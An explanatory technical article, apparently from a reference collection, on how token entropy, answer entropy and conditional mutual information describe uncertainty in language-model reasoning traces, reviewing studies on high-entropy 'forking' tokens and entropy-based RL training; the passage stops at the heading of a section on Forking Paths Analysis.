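# How a language model's uncertainty is distributed over its reasoning steps and branches

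## Token entropy, answer entropy and conditional mutual information

A language model is a neural network that gives each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. When the model reasons in writing before it answers, one token gets nearly all the probability at some positions, while several share it at others. Entropy, a measure from information theory, describes how spread out the probabilities are at each position, and researchers use it to look for places where the reasoning could have gone another way.

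A language model's uncertainty about its next token can easily differ from its uncertainty about the final answer. Many next tokens can be plausible even when they all lead to the same answer. The model can also be nearly certain of the next token when the one unlikely alternative would have changed the answer.

### From a prefix to the next token

Generation runs in a loop. The model reads the prompt and everything written so far (together, the prefix) and computes a vector of internal activations at each token position, the hidden state. From the hidden state at the last position, in the last layer, it computes a score for each vocabulary entry, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

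p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number the user chooses. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process. Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* that as T approaches 0, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1, and as T grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely.

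Many set-ups also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) uses a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. The top-k setting keeps only the 20 most likely tokens, and the top-p setting keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. These settings are common for reasoning models, and they affect measurements of uncertainty.

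In chain-of-thought, a model writes out intermediate steps, together called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Users can prompt a model for these steps, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 write them by default. Each sampled token becomes part of the prefix for all later tokens, so a single draw can change the rest of the trace, and the same question asked twice can produce different traces and different answers.

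### Token entropy

Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution at one position t:

H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) ln p_t(v)

The entropy is in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm. Some papers use base 2 and report bits; one bit is 0.693 nats. The entropy is zero when one token has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. Moslonka and colleagues give a vocabulary size of 131,072 tokens for the open model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, so its maximum entropy is 11.78 nats.

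K equally likely tokens have an entropy of ln K, so exp(H) converts an entropy H into an effective number of options. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how training on outside text makes models forget, counts a token as high-entropy at 2.0 or above and as low-entropy at 0.5 or below, which correspond to about 7.4 and 1.6 effective options. The effective number can be high even when one token is much more likely than the rest. If one token has probability 0.8 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.2 equally, the entropy is 1.88 nats, or 6.6 effective options.

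Moslonka and colleagues note that the entropy at a position is the same whichever token the model draws. Surprisal, −ln p of the token drawn, depends on the draw, and entropy is its average over all possible draws. If a position has two candidate tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the surprisal is 0.105 nats if the model draws the first and 2.303 nats if it draws the second, while the entropy is 0.325 nats in both cases.

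Researchers often average token entropy over a span of text. Gwak and colleagues split each trace into steps at blank lines and take the mean over the tokens in each step. This mean can hide a spike. If one position in a 50-token step has an entropy of 1.386 and the others have zero, the step's mean is only 0.028.

### Answer entropy

Answer entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over final answers, given the text written so far. It doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a model that will certainly answer 15 has an answer entropy of zero even if the correct answer is 12.

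Researchers can measure answer entropy by resampling. They cut the trace at some position, let the model continue to the end many times, and count the answers. If 70 of 100 continuations give the answer 12 and 30 give 15, the estimated probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is 0.611 nats. This method follows the definition directly, but it takes a lot of compute, and small samples tend to miss rare answers and therefore underestimate the entropy.

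Forcing an answer takes less compute. The researcher cuts the trace, appends a prompt such as "the answer is", and uses the model's distribution over what comes next as a proxy for its distribution over answers. *IAPO* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to reason in fewer tokens, appends a short marker that closes the reasoning and opens the answer. It stores the model's computations for the prefix, so each check requires only a pass over the few added tokens and can be run at every position of a trace. It reads the distribution at a single position, so it measures only the distribution over the answer's first token. This is enough for a multiple-choice question with options A to D, but it can't distinguish the answers 127 and 145 in a model that splits numbers into digits, because both start with 1.

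The two methods also differ in that resampling measures which answers the model would reach if it kept reasoning, while forcing measures which answers it would give if it had to stop now. On a long calculation that the model always gets right, the resampled answer entropy is zero from the first word, but the forced answer entropy may start high and fall only as the model writes out the intermediate results.

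### The chain rule

The chain rule of entropy splits the uncertainty about two things into the uncertainty about the first and what then remains about the second:

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X)

The last term, the conditional entropy, is an average over the possible values of X. For example, suppose an answer has two digits, each its own token. The first digit is 1 or 2 with equal probability. After a 1 the second digit is certain, and after a 2 all ten digits are equally likely. The first digit contributes 0.693 nats. The second contributes 2.303 nats half the time, or 1.151 on average, so the answer entropy is 1.844 nats.

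This example shows why one measure in use is only a proxy for answer entropy. Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, appends the correct answer to a partial trace, runs a model on the text, and averages the token entropy over the positions of the answer. Here the average is 0.347 nats if the correct answer starts with a 1 and 1.498 nats if it starts with a 2, although the answer entropy is the same in both cases. Guo's measure follows only the correct answer's path through the tree of possible answers and divides by the length of that path. Its changes over a trace can still be informative, but its level isn't the entropy of the answer distribution.

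### Conditional mutual information and its ceiling

Conditional mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another when a third is already known. Guo applies it to a whole reasoning chain, subtracting the entropy of the answer given the question and the chain from the entropy of the answer given the question alone. He et al. apply it to one token at a time, where it has a simple upper limit.

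Fix a prefix c, and let X be the next token and A the final answer. The chain rule can split their joint entropy in either order:

H(X, A | c) = H(X | c) + H(A | X, c) = H(A | c) + H(X | A, c)

Rearranging gives two expressions for the same quantity:

I(X; A | c) = H(A | c) − H(A | X, c) = H(X | c) − H(X | A, c)

The first expression is the average fall in answer entropy when the token becomes known. The second is the token entropy, H(X | c), less whatever part of it would remain if someone already knew the final answer. That remainder cannot be negative, so

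I(X; A | c) ≤ H(X | c).

The information a token carries about the answer, given the prefix, cannot exceed the token entropy at that position or, by the first expression, the answer entropy.

The token entropy at a position can differ greatly from the information the token gives about the answer. Suppose a model is about to write "so", "thus", "hence" or "therefore", each with probability 0.25, and the distribution of final answers is the same whichever it writes. The token entropy is ln 4, or 1.386 nats, but the token gives no information about the answer. Now suppose that at another position, one token has probability 0.9 and always leads to the answer 12, and another has probability 0.1 and always leads to 15. The token entropy is only 0.325 nats, but the answer entropy falls from 0.325 nats to zero once the token is chosen, so the token gives 0.325 nats of information about the answer.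 The first position has more than four times the token entropy of the second, so a search for the highest token entropy would rank it first.

Real positions mostly fall in between, and a token can carry little information about the answer even when the choice of token shifts an answer's probability by 20 percentage points. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and the answer is 12 in 80% of continuations after the first and in 60% after the second. The answer entropy is 0.611 nats before the token, as in the example of 100 continuations, and averages 0.587 nats after it. The token therefore carries 0.024 nats of information about the answer, about 3.5% of its own entropy of 0.693 nats.

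The rest of the token entropy, H(X | A, c), includes all variation that has no bearing on the answer, such as synonyms and formatting. Cao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found such variation in *TreeAdv*, a training method that grows several continuations from high-entropy positions. Some of those positions were mainly whitespace, brackets or LaTeX commands, where branching seldom gave alternatives with a different meaning, so they keep a list of such tokens and never branch there. But the remainder can also include a choice between algebra and geometry on a problem where both methods lead to the same answers with the same probabilities. This choice is a real decision about how to reason, but it adds nothing to the mutual information with the answer.

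Token entropy is only an upper bound on the information a token carries about the answer, so a high-entropy token may still carry little. *ARES* (2025), which adapts the length of a multimodal model's reasoning to the difficulty of the problem, predicts that the information each step carries about the correct answer is concentrated in windows of high entropy. The bound is compatible with that prediction but doesn't imply it, since the entropy in those windows could come from a choice between synonyms.

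He and colleagues use the chain rule for mutual information, by which the information a trace carries about the answer equals the sum of what each token carries given all the tokens before it. This doesn't imply their further claim that keeping the k tokens with the highest values best preserves the information in the whole trace. For example, a model might write a plus or a minus at even odds, later write another sign at even odds, and answer with the product of the two. The first sign carries no information about the answer, and the second carries 0.693 nats given the first. But someone who sees only the second sign learns nothing about the answer. A token's value depends on the tokens before it, so a token with a low value may still be needed.

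The estimate by He and colleagues also differs from the definition because it compares the answer entropy just before and just after the one token the model drew, whereas the mutual information averages over all the tokens it might have drawn. Suppose a token with probability 0.9 settles the answer as 12, and a token with probability 0.1 leaves an even choice between 12 and 15. The answer entropy is 0.199 nats before the draw. It falls to zero if the model draws the likely token and rises to 0.693 if it draws the unlikely one. A single draw therefore gives an estimate of either 0.199 or −0.495, while the mutual information is 0.129. The estimate can even exceed the token entropy, which is the upper limit on the mutual information. If a token with probability 0.01 settles an otherwise even choice, drawing it lowers the answer entropy by 0.693 nats, although the token entropy is only 0.056.

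The other departure comes from forcing the answer. With resampling, the distribution of answers before a token is exactly the weighted average of the distributions after each possible token, because every continuation begins with one of those tokens. The derivation relies on this property, which forced answers lack. If the model is about to write the result of a multiplication and only one result is possible, the token entropy is zero and the resampled answer entropy cannot change. A forced answer may still become much sharper once the product is written, because the model no longer has to work it out while producing the answer. The fall in entropy then reflects progress in the calculation rather than a choice between tokens. Estimating mutual information from resampled answers avoids this problem but takes much more computation.

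### Two senses of "concentrate"

The literature uses "concentrate" in two opposite ways. A distribution that concentrates puts most of its probability on a few tokens and so has low entropy, whereas entropy is high where uncertainty concentrates. Cao and colleagues use both senses in *TreeAdv*. They write that a small number of positions "concentrate higher ambiguity", and later link a quick drop in entropy during training to "policy concentration", the policy being the model's distribution over what to write. The claim that a model "concentrates at the start of a branch" could therefore mean that it has nearly settled on a token there or that it is most uncertain there. Saying that a distribution "narrows" and that uncertainty "gathers" is safer.

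### Measuring token entropy

An entropy value depends on the temperature used to compute it. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025), a study of how to stop models from overthinking, divides the logits by the decoding temperature first, so its entropies describe the distribution that generation draws from. Moslonka and colleagues point out that vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, and OpenAI's interface typically return probabilities at T = 1 whatever the sampling temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, lowering the temperature to 0.6 changes them to 0.975 and 0.025, and the entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.117 nats. The entropy of four equally likely synonyms stays at 1.386 nats, so the lower temperature widens the entropy gap between the harmless choice among synonyms and the decisive choice between two tokens.

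Cutting off unlikely tokens can reduce the entropy further. With a top-p of 0.95 applied after that temperature, the leading token alone passes the threshold and the other is dropped. A measurement at T = 1 would still give 0.325 nats, even though only one token could be generated. Lower temperatures and cuts of this kind never raise the entropy, so the value at T = 1 remains a valid but loose upper bound on the information in traces sampled this way.

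Entropy measurements also depend on where the text came from. Teacher forcing means measuring a model's token probabilities on a given text instead of on text that it generates. If the model wrote that text from the same prompt, teacher forcing is a quick way to recover the distributions it had during generation. On text from elsewhere, the results change. Diao and colleagues plotted entropy against probability for both kinds of text. Tokens in the model's own samples had either high probability or high entropy. The outside text contained a marked cluster with low probability and low entropy, where the model's distribution was narrow but the text continued with a different token. In their example, the model would label a picture "ball", but the training text labels it "truncated icosahedron". The model would seldom have written a prefix containing such a token, so the entropies that follow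 are weaker evidence about its own reasoning. In Guo's study, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B wrote the solutions and Qwen3-8B supplied the probabilities. The entropies therefore describe Qwen3-8B's uncertainty about the answer, which may differ from that of the model that wrote the solution.

Then there is the size of the vocabulary. Computing the sum over more than 100,000 tokens at every position takes memory, and much software returns only the likeliest few, so many papers estimate entropy from the top 20 tokens. They treat the rest in different ways. Cao and colleagues count every other token as zero. *AdaKP* (2026), a method for choosing which hints to give a model in training, rescales the leading probabilities so that they add up to 1. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), a study of errors in machine-read documents, merges all unseen tokens into a single outcome and shows that the result cannot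 exceed the true entropy. The chain rule explains why. If the unseen tokens have total probability ε, then

H = h(ε) + (1 − ε) H_top + ε H_tail

where h(ε) is the entropy of the choice between the top group and the tail, and the other two terms are the entropies within each group. Merging the tail drops only the last term, which is never negative.

For most positions the loss from truncation is trivial. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and found that the median probability outside the ten likeliest tokens was below 0.0001. Diao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.999 between top-20 and exact entropy. But these figures summarize all tokens, so they can hide large errors at the rare positions with a long tail, which are the ones a search for high entropy finds. *AdaKP* bounds the error at such positions. With 5% of the probability missing and a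 vocabulary of about 150,000, it can reach roughly 0.6 nats, nearly twice the entropy of the decisive position with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the software samples from only the 50 likeliest tokens, a bound by Moslonka and colleagues implies that the tokens outside the top 20 contribute at most about 0.32 nats for the same 5%. Twenty outcomes also can't have an entropy above ln 20, or 3.0 nats, so a top-20 estimate understates the entropy of every position above that limit.

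All of this requires access to the model's probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute them in full. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers in late 2026, directs them to remove the parameters for log-probabilities and temperature unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's strongest model, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so developers can't compute their token entropy. For GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, they can compute it only with the built-in reasoning switched off.

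Documented support may not fully work either. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum from spring 2026, users tested the previous generation of models. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the sampled token but failed with a server error when a user asked for two or more alternatives. A later test got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 and an error from GPT-5.4-mini. The sampled token's log-probability alone gives its surprisal, which is one sample of the quantity whose average is the entropy. Asking a closed model the same question many times and counting its answers still works, because that needs only the text. It gives the answer entropy before the first reasoning step.

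## Where token entropy is high: a million tokens from Qwen3-8B

A token can't carry more information about the answer than its entropy, so a search for decision points, where the choice of token changes the distribution of final answers, can start with the positions of highest entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurement of those positions. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, the questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. They ran the model at a temperature of 1 in its thinking mode, which writes a long reasoning trace before the answer, and computed the token entropy at more than a million positions.

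They conclude that a minority of tokens with high entropy steer the reasoning down different paths, and they call these "forking tokens". But they apply the label to every token above an entropy threshold, whether or not a different token there would have changed the path, so "high-entropy token" is a more neutral name.

### A skewed distribution

Of the tokens, 50.64% had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. If only two tokens are possible, an entropy of 0.01 means probabilities of about 0.9987 and 0.0013, so at about half of all positions the model gave nearly all the probability to one token. An entropy of 0.672 corresponds to 1.96 effective options, which is about as uncertain as an even choice between two tokens.

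The threshold of 0.672 is the 80th percentile of entropy in the sample. A 60/40 split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.673, just above the threshold. A more lopsided choice between two tokens falls below it, even if that choice determines the answer. A position with a long tail of unlikely alternatives can exceed it, even if none of them would affect the answer.

Later measurements found the same skew. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on 45.9 million tokens from three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen over seven datasets. These are Qwen models trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), about 25% of the tokens that a model wrote during training had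 high entropy. Failed responses had more tokens in the high-entropy tail than successful ones, but the two distributions were nearly identical at low entropy. The skew is therefore well established for Qwen models and their descendants on problems with checkable answers, but less so for other families.

Wang and colleagues attribute this uneven spread of entropy to pretraining and the need for fluent text. Conventional reinforcement learning often draws each action from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread, so all steps are equally uncertain. A language model, by contrast, has learned from a huge body of text how most words and formulas continue, so it is uncertain at only some positions.

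Researchers also disagree about how to set the threshold for high entropy. A percentile cutoff always marks the same share of tokens, even in a trace where nearly every token has low entropy. *SPINE* (2025), a method for training a model on its own test questions, instead derives a threshold from the entropy histogram of each response, because a fixed percentage can select too many or too few tokens when the entropy scale shifts. A fixed cutoff in nats may mark no tokens once training has lowered the model's entropy.

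### Connecting words and word endings

Wang and colleagues took each token that appeared more than 100 times, averaged its entropy over all its occurrences, and looked at the 100 tokens with the highest averages and the 100 with the lowest. The high group included "wait", "however" and "unless", which mark a contrast or a change of direction, as well as "thus", "also", "since" and "because". It also included "suppose", "assume", "given" and "define", which introduce assumptions in mathematical text. The low group was mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas.

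Guan and colleagues likewise found mainly transition words among the tokens that contributed most to the average entropy. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter filter to the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. They took the top 5% of tokens in each trace and kept a segment only if most tokens in a five-token window were in that top 5%. The most frequent words included "maybe", "perhaps", "seems", "wait", "check" and "hold".

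These lists are suggestive, but they show the words the model sampled, while entropy is a property of the distribution it sampled from. A connecting word often opens a sentence or clause, where grammar allows many continuations. High entropy at "however" could come from competition with "therefore", which would change the argument, or with "but", which would not. Average entropy doesn't distinguish the two cases. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example of a choice that doesn't affect the argument, in which entropy-based methods flag a position where the candidates are "company" and "company's".

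Guan and colleagues displayed only complete English words, which adds to the impression of logical structure. Their display leaves out the whitespace, brackets and LaTeX commands that Cao and colleagues found at some high-entropy positions.

### The two-temperature experiment

Wang and colleagues then set separate temperatures for the two groups of tokens. At each position they computed the entropy and divided the logits by T_high if the entropy exceeded 0.672, or by T_low otherwise. They varied one temperature while holding the other at 1, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025.

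Lowering T_high hurt accuracy much more than lowering T_low. Raising T_high moderately improved accuracy, while raising T_low did much worse and could make the model write nonsense. The researchers infer that high-entropy tokens work as forks and benefit from even more randomness. The abstract of the conference version of *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* describes the result more strongly, as "quantitatively confirming their role as decision points in reasoning".

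Part of the contrast follows from the shape of the distributions. Halving the temperature changes a 60/40 choice to about 69/31, but it shifts a choice with probabilities of 0.9987 and 0.0013 by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Lowering T_low therefore makes little difference at most of the positions it applies to, whatever their role in the reasoning.

Raising T_low does damage for a different reason. Suppose one token has probability 0.999 and a thousand wrong ones share the remaining 0.001 equally, so the entropy is only 0.015 nats. At a temperature of 2, the correct token's probability drops to 0.5 because all thousand wrong tokens become more likely. A model that completes words and formulas correctly only half the time will produce nonsense, even if none of these positions offers a meaningful choice.

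The effect of T_high on accuracy is more informative because it shows that some choices at high-entropy positions affect the answer, at least in combination. But the intervention changes the temperature at every high-entropy position at once. A trace of 10,000 tokens has about 2,000 such positions, and a few dozen could account for the whole effect. Low temperatures can also make a model repeat itself, which lowers accuracy even if no single token is decisive.

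### What training does to the entropy

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, the model writes a group of responses to each problem, and each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in responses with a negative advantage less likely. All tokens in a response share the same advantage, including those that didn't affect whether the answer was correct.

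Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips problems where the responses are all right or all wrong and limits how far one update can move a token's probability. The base model had learned to continue text but had not had this kind of training. The trained model then wrote 16 responses to each question in six mathematics benchmarks. The researchers used teacher forcing to run versions saved at different stages of training over those responses, and marked the 20% of positions with the highest entropy for each version.

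After 1,360 training steps, 86.67% of these positions were the same as in the base model. Two random selections of 20% would overlap by only 20%. Most of the change came in two drops, from 98.70% to 93.04% between steps 112 and 160, and from 93.03% to 87.45% between steps 800 and 864.

The overlap is good evidence that mostly the same positions stayed uncertain after training. It is less clear how much of the overlap is specific to reasoning. Word endings are predictable to any competent language model, so two unrelated models would probably agree on the uncertain positions far more often than chance. The overlap also reflects only how positions rank by entropy, so a model could keep the same high-entropy positions and still come to prefer different tokens there.

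Wang and colleagues also claim that RLVR mainly changes the entropy of tokens that already had high entropy. They grouped positions by their entropy in the base model, in steps of 5%, and found that those with higher initial entropy tended to show larger increases after training, which supports the claim. They draw the same conclusion from a graph that tracks the percentiles of the entropy distribution during training, but their description of the graph contradicts it. They write that the range of fluctuation "steadily diminishes" from the 0th percentile to the 100th, which would mean that low-entropy tokens fluctuate most. They may have reversed the order by mistake, or the statement could be true of relative changes, since a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 nats is tenfold but adds only 0.0009 nats.

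*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, provides independent support. It compares a base model with the same model after 200 training steps, using 2,048 tokens from 32 mathematics prompts. The rank correlation between a token's entropy and how much training changed it was 0.95. The top 10% of tokens by entropy accounted for 70.3% of the total change, and the top half for 99.8%. The sample is small and covers only mathematics.

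Some of this concentration follows from how the softmax works. At a temperature of 1, the derivative of a drawn token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is

∂ ln p(v) / ∂z_v = 1 − p(v)

If the model draws a token with probability 0.999, the derivative is 0.001; at probability 0.5, it is 0.5. With equal advantages, the gradient on the second token's own logit is therefore 500 times as large. Training would change high-entropy positions most even if nothing in the training signal indicated which positions mattered for the answer. The exceptions are improbable tokens drawn at low-entropy positions, such as a wrong digit where the model was nearly certain of the right one. Their derivative is close to 1.

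### Training on the top 20% of tokens

In the experiment that gives the paper its title, Wang and colleagues trained with DAPO as before but used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch to update the model. The model still wrote complete responses and was rewarded in the same way. Both versions used DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. The table gives the results, with averages over six mathematics benchmarks and changes relative to training on all tokens.

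| Base model | Average, all tokens | Average, top 20% | AIME 2024, change in points | AIME 2025, change in points | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.59 | 70.69 | +7.71 | +11.04 | +24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.40 | 64.39 | +5.21 | +4.79 | +61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.71 | 54.23 | +1.25 | +0.83 | +37% |

On Qwen3-32B, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 45.63% to 56.67%, which is about three more correct answers on the 30-question set. Qwen3-8B was nearly unchanged. The largest model's gains were concentrated in the hardest benchmarks, while two of the others, MATH500 and Minerva, moved by about half a point or less. Each score averages 16 responses per question, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

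Longer responses may explain part of the gain, since they give the model more room to work and check. They can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-8B's responses also grew by more than a third with hardly any benefit.

Qwen3-8B did about equally well when trained on the 10%, 20% or 50% highest-entropy tokens. The two larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse with all tokens. Qwen3-8B did substantially worse when trained on only the bottom 80%. Keeping about 20% also maintained the highest average entropy during training, so Wang and colleagues suggest that these tokens help the model explore different solutions. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the 32B model trained on the top 10% or 20% of tokens also beat the one trained on all of them, even though the training problems were mathematical.

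The advantage may not extend to other model families. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training problems, so the researchers first trained it on 10,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. The version trained on high-entropy tokens then did better, but both versions scored so low on AIME 2024 that the researchers regard the result as less convincing.

A comparison with randomly chosen tokens can show whether entropy is a good way to select tokens or whether most tokens are redundant. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, training Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO. The average score over four benchmarks was 34.39 with all tokens, 34.35 with only high-entropy tokens and 33.70 with a random 20%. The spread over repeated runs was about as large as these differences. The similar scores for all tokens and high-entropy tokens agree with the near-zero change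 Wang and colleagues found at this size, but a random fifth of the tokens did almost as well. On AIME, the random selection scored highest, with 8.12 against 5.83 for all tokens and 1.84 for high-entropy tokens.

A random selection of tokens works because its gradient is a noisy estimate of the full gradient, so being able to discard 80% of the tokens doesn't show that the remaining 20% are special. Li and colleagues' AIME result deserves less weight. They trained on different problems from Wang and colleagues and accepted only answers in a strict format, so their models scored near the bottom of the scale. Wang and colleagues' full-token run reached 33.33 on AIME 2024 from the same base model.

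Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough*, found more support for selecting training tokens by entropy. In text-only mathematics, training on the 10% or 20% of tokens with the highest entropy gave better results on AIME 2024 than training on all tokens, and much better results than training on random selections. On questions about images, the same method did slightly worse than training on all tokens. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, the average score over seven benchmarks was 57.11 with all tokens, 56.54 with the top 20% and 56.50 with the top 40%. High-entropy tokens did only slightly better than random ones on these image questions.

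To find the reason, Jin and colleagues added noise to the image and measured how much each next-token distribution changed. The top 20% of tokens by entropy included only 59% of the tokens most sensitive to the image. A clear image often rules out alternatives, so a token that reports what the image shows may have low entropy because the model is using that evidence. By the definition of mutual information, such a token can carry only a little information about the answer once the image is given, but reinforcing it may still teach the model to read images correctly. Selecting tokens by both image sensitivity and entropy raised the average to 58.82.

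Low-entropy tokens may be worth keeping in text as well. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) treats them as carriers of knowledge and trains on them under different constraints from other tokens. Relying on high-entropy tokens also carries a risk. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) finds that in small Qwen2.5 models, high-entropy positions tend to produce low-probability tokens, and too much weight on those can make training unstable.

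The evidence for selecting tokens by entropy is strongest for large Qwen models on hard text-only math problems. At 8 billion parameters, the selection seems to make little difference on average, and with images it slightly lowers performance. The studies also weight the selected tokens differently. In their formula, Wang and colleagues divide the sum over the selected tokens by the total number of tokens, whereas Jin and colleagues divide by the number selected, which gives each one five times the weight when 20% are selected.

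### Effective options and the length of the reasoning

Jiang and colleagues see high-entropy tokens more as a source of excess length than as useful exploration. Their method, Adaptive Entropy-Sparing, samples several responses to a problem and takes the shortest correct one as a reference. In longer correct responses, it lowers the advantage of high-entropy tokens only if they come after the reference length.

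They motivate this with a simple model of branching. They call the effective number of options, B_t = exp(H_t), the branching factor. They assume that the probability of starting an extra round of checking or backtracking is

q_t = 1 − exp(−αB_t)

where α is a positive constant. If this probability stays the same from one round to the next, the number of extra rounds follows a geometric distribution with mean q_t / (1 − q_t), which equals exp(αB_t) − 1. With a basic cost of ℓ₀ tokens to finish and c tokens per round, the expected remaining length is

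L_t ≈ ℓ₀ + c(exp(αB_t) − 1)

When αB_t is at most 1, exp(αB_t) − 1 lies between αB_t and 2αB_t. Jiang and colleagues conclude that c₁B_t ≤ L_t ≤ c₂B_t for some constants c₁ and c₂, and therefore that the remaining length scales with the exponential of the token entropy.

The algebra is correct, but the link between entropy and extra reasoning comes from the assumed formula for q_t. Four equally likely synonyms give a branching factor of 4, the same as four different lines of argument. Even a token with no uncertainty has a branching factor of 1, so the formula gives it a positive chance of starting another check.

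The bounds are also loose enough to hold when expected length barely depends on entropy. With ℓ₀ = 1,000, c = 100 and α = 0.1, doubling the branching factor from 1 to 2 raises the expected length from 1,011 to 1,022 tokens, about 1%, and the bounds still hold with c₁ = 10 and c₂ = 1,020. The model also assumes a constant q_t, which fits stretches where entropy changes little from token to token, but real traces mix near-certain tokens with occasional entropy peaks. Jiang and colleagues present the model as an explanation and rely on the experiments for evidence.

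In one of these, they compared longer correct responses with the shortest correct response to the same problem. The longer ones had a higher mean token entropy, by 0.031 nats on AIME 2024, 0.056 on AMC (another American competition) and 0.066 on AIME 2025. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that the entropy caused the length, because a response with repeated rechecking will contain more words like "wait" whatever started the rechecking.

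In a more direct test of the effect on the answer, Jiang and colleagues cut the 7-billion-parameter model's traces on MATH-500 at high-entropy transitions and made it answer from what remained. Removing the last segment saved 26.8% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four saved 67.4% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. On these problems, many late high-entropy tokens led to text the model didn't need. The test doesn't show whether this is also true of earlier ones, and it measures accuracy over the whole benchmark, so corrections and new errors may cancel out.

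The training method also cut average length by 47% to 53% and raised average accuracy by 1.1 to 3.8 points across the two model sizes and two groups of benchmarks. Wang and colleagues improved models by training only on high-entropy tokens, while Jiang and colleagues did so by penalizing late high-entropy tokens. Evidently, one can't tell from high entropy alone whether a token helps the reasoning or merely prolongs it.

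### How much of this uncertainty can concern the answer

The two-temperature experiment and the training experiments alter thousands of positions together and measure average accuracy, so they don't show that any particular high-entropy token changes the answer. But Wang and colleagues' distribution can be used to estimate roughly how many of these tokens could matter.

In a 10,000-token AIME trace with these proportions, the 2,000 high-entropy positions have a combined token entropy of at least 1,344 nats. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so the answer entropy at the start is at most ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats. By the chain rule for mutual information, the total information that successive tokens carry about the answer, averaged over traces, can't exceed this. So at most about 0.5% of the entropy at the high-entropy positions can be information about the final answer.

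A token that settles an even choice between two answers carries 0.693 nats, so the total is enough for fewer than ten such tokens. Alternatively, it is enough for about 285 weaker decision points, where one option gives an answer a 60% probability and the other gives it 80%. The actual number of decision points should be much smaller, because a model that often solves the problem starts with an answer entropy well below the maximum. Most of the entropy at high-entropy tokens must therefore be about something other than the answer.

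The calculation doesn't rule out errors at low-entropy tokens. If a trace has 5,000 near-certain tokens, each with a 0.1% chance of a slip such as a wrong digit, it will contain five slips on average. Each of these tokens has an entropy of only 0.008 nats, but any one slip could change the answer.

The highest-entropy tokens are not necessarily the best places for a model to branch during training. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) compares ways of choosing the branching points. Branching at the highest-entropy tokens, which tend to lie close together, gave a pass rate of 12.0. Keeping the branching points at least 10% of the response length apart raised it to 15.3, and choosing them by the entropy of whole sentences raised it to 17.3, so spacing explains only part of the difference. Researchers have to replace a particular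 token and resample the continuation to find out whether it changes the answer.

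## Testing decision points by resampling the continuation

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Forking Paths Analysis, a systematic way to replace tokens and resample the continuations. It calls a token a forking token if replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different outcome. Wang and colleagues later used the term more loosely, for any token above an entropy threshold.

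### Forking Paths Analysis step by step

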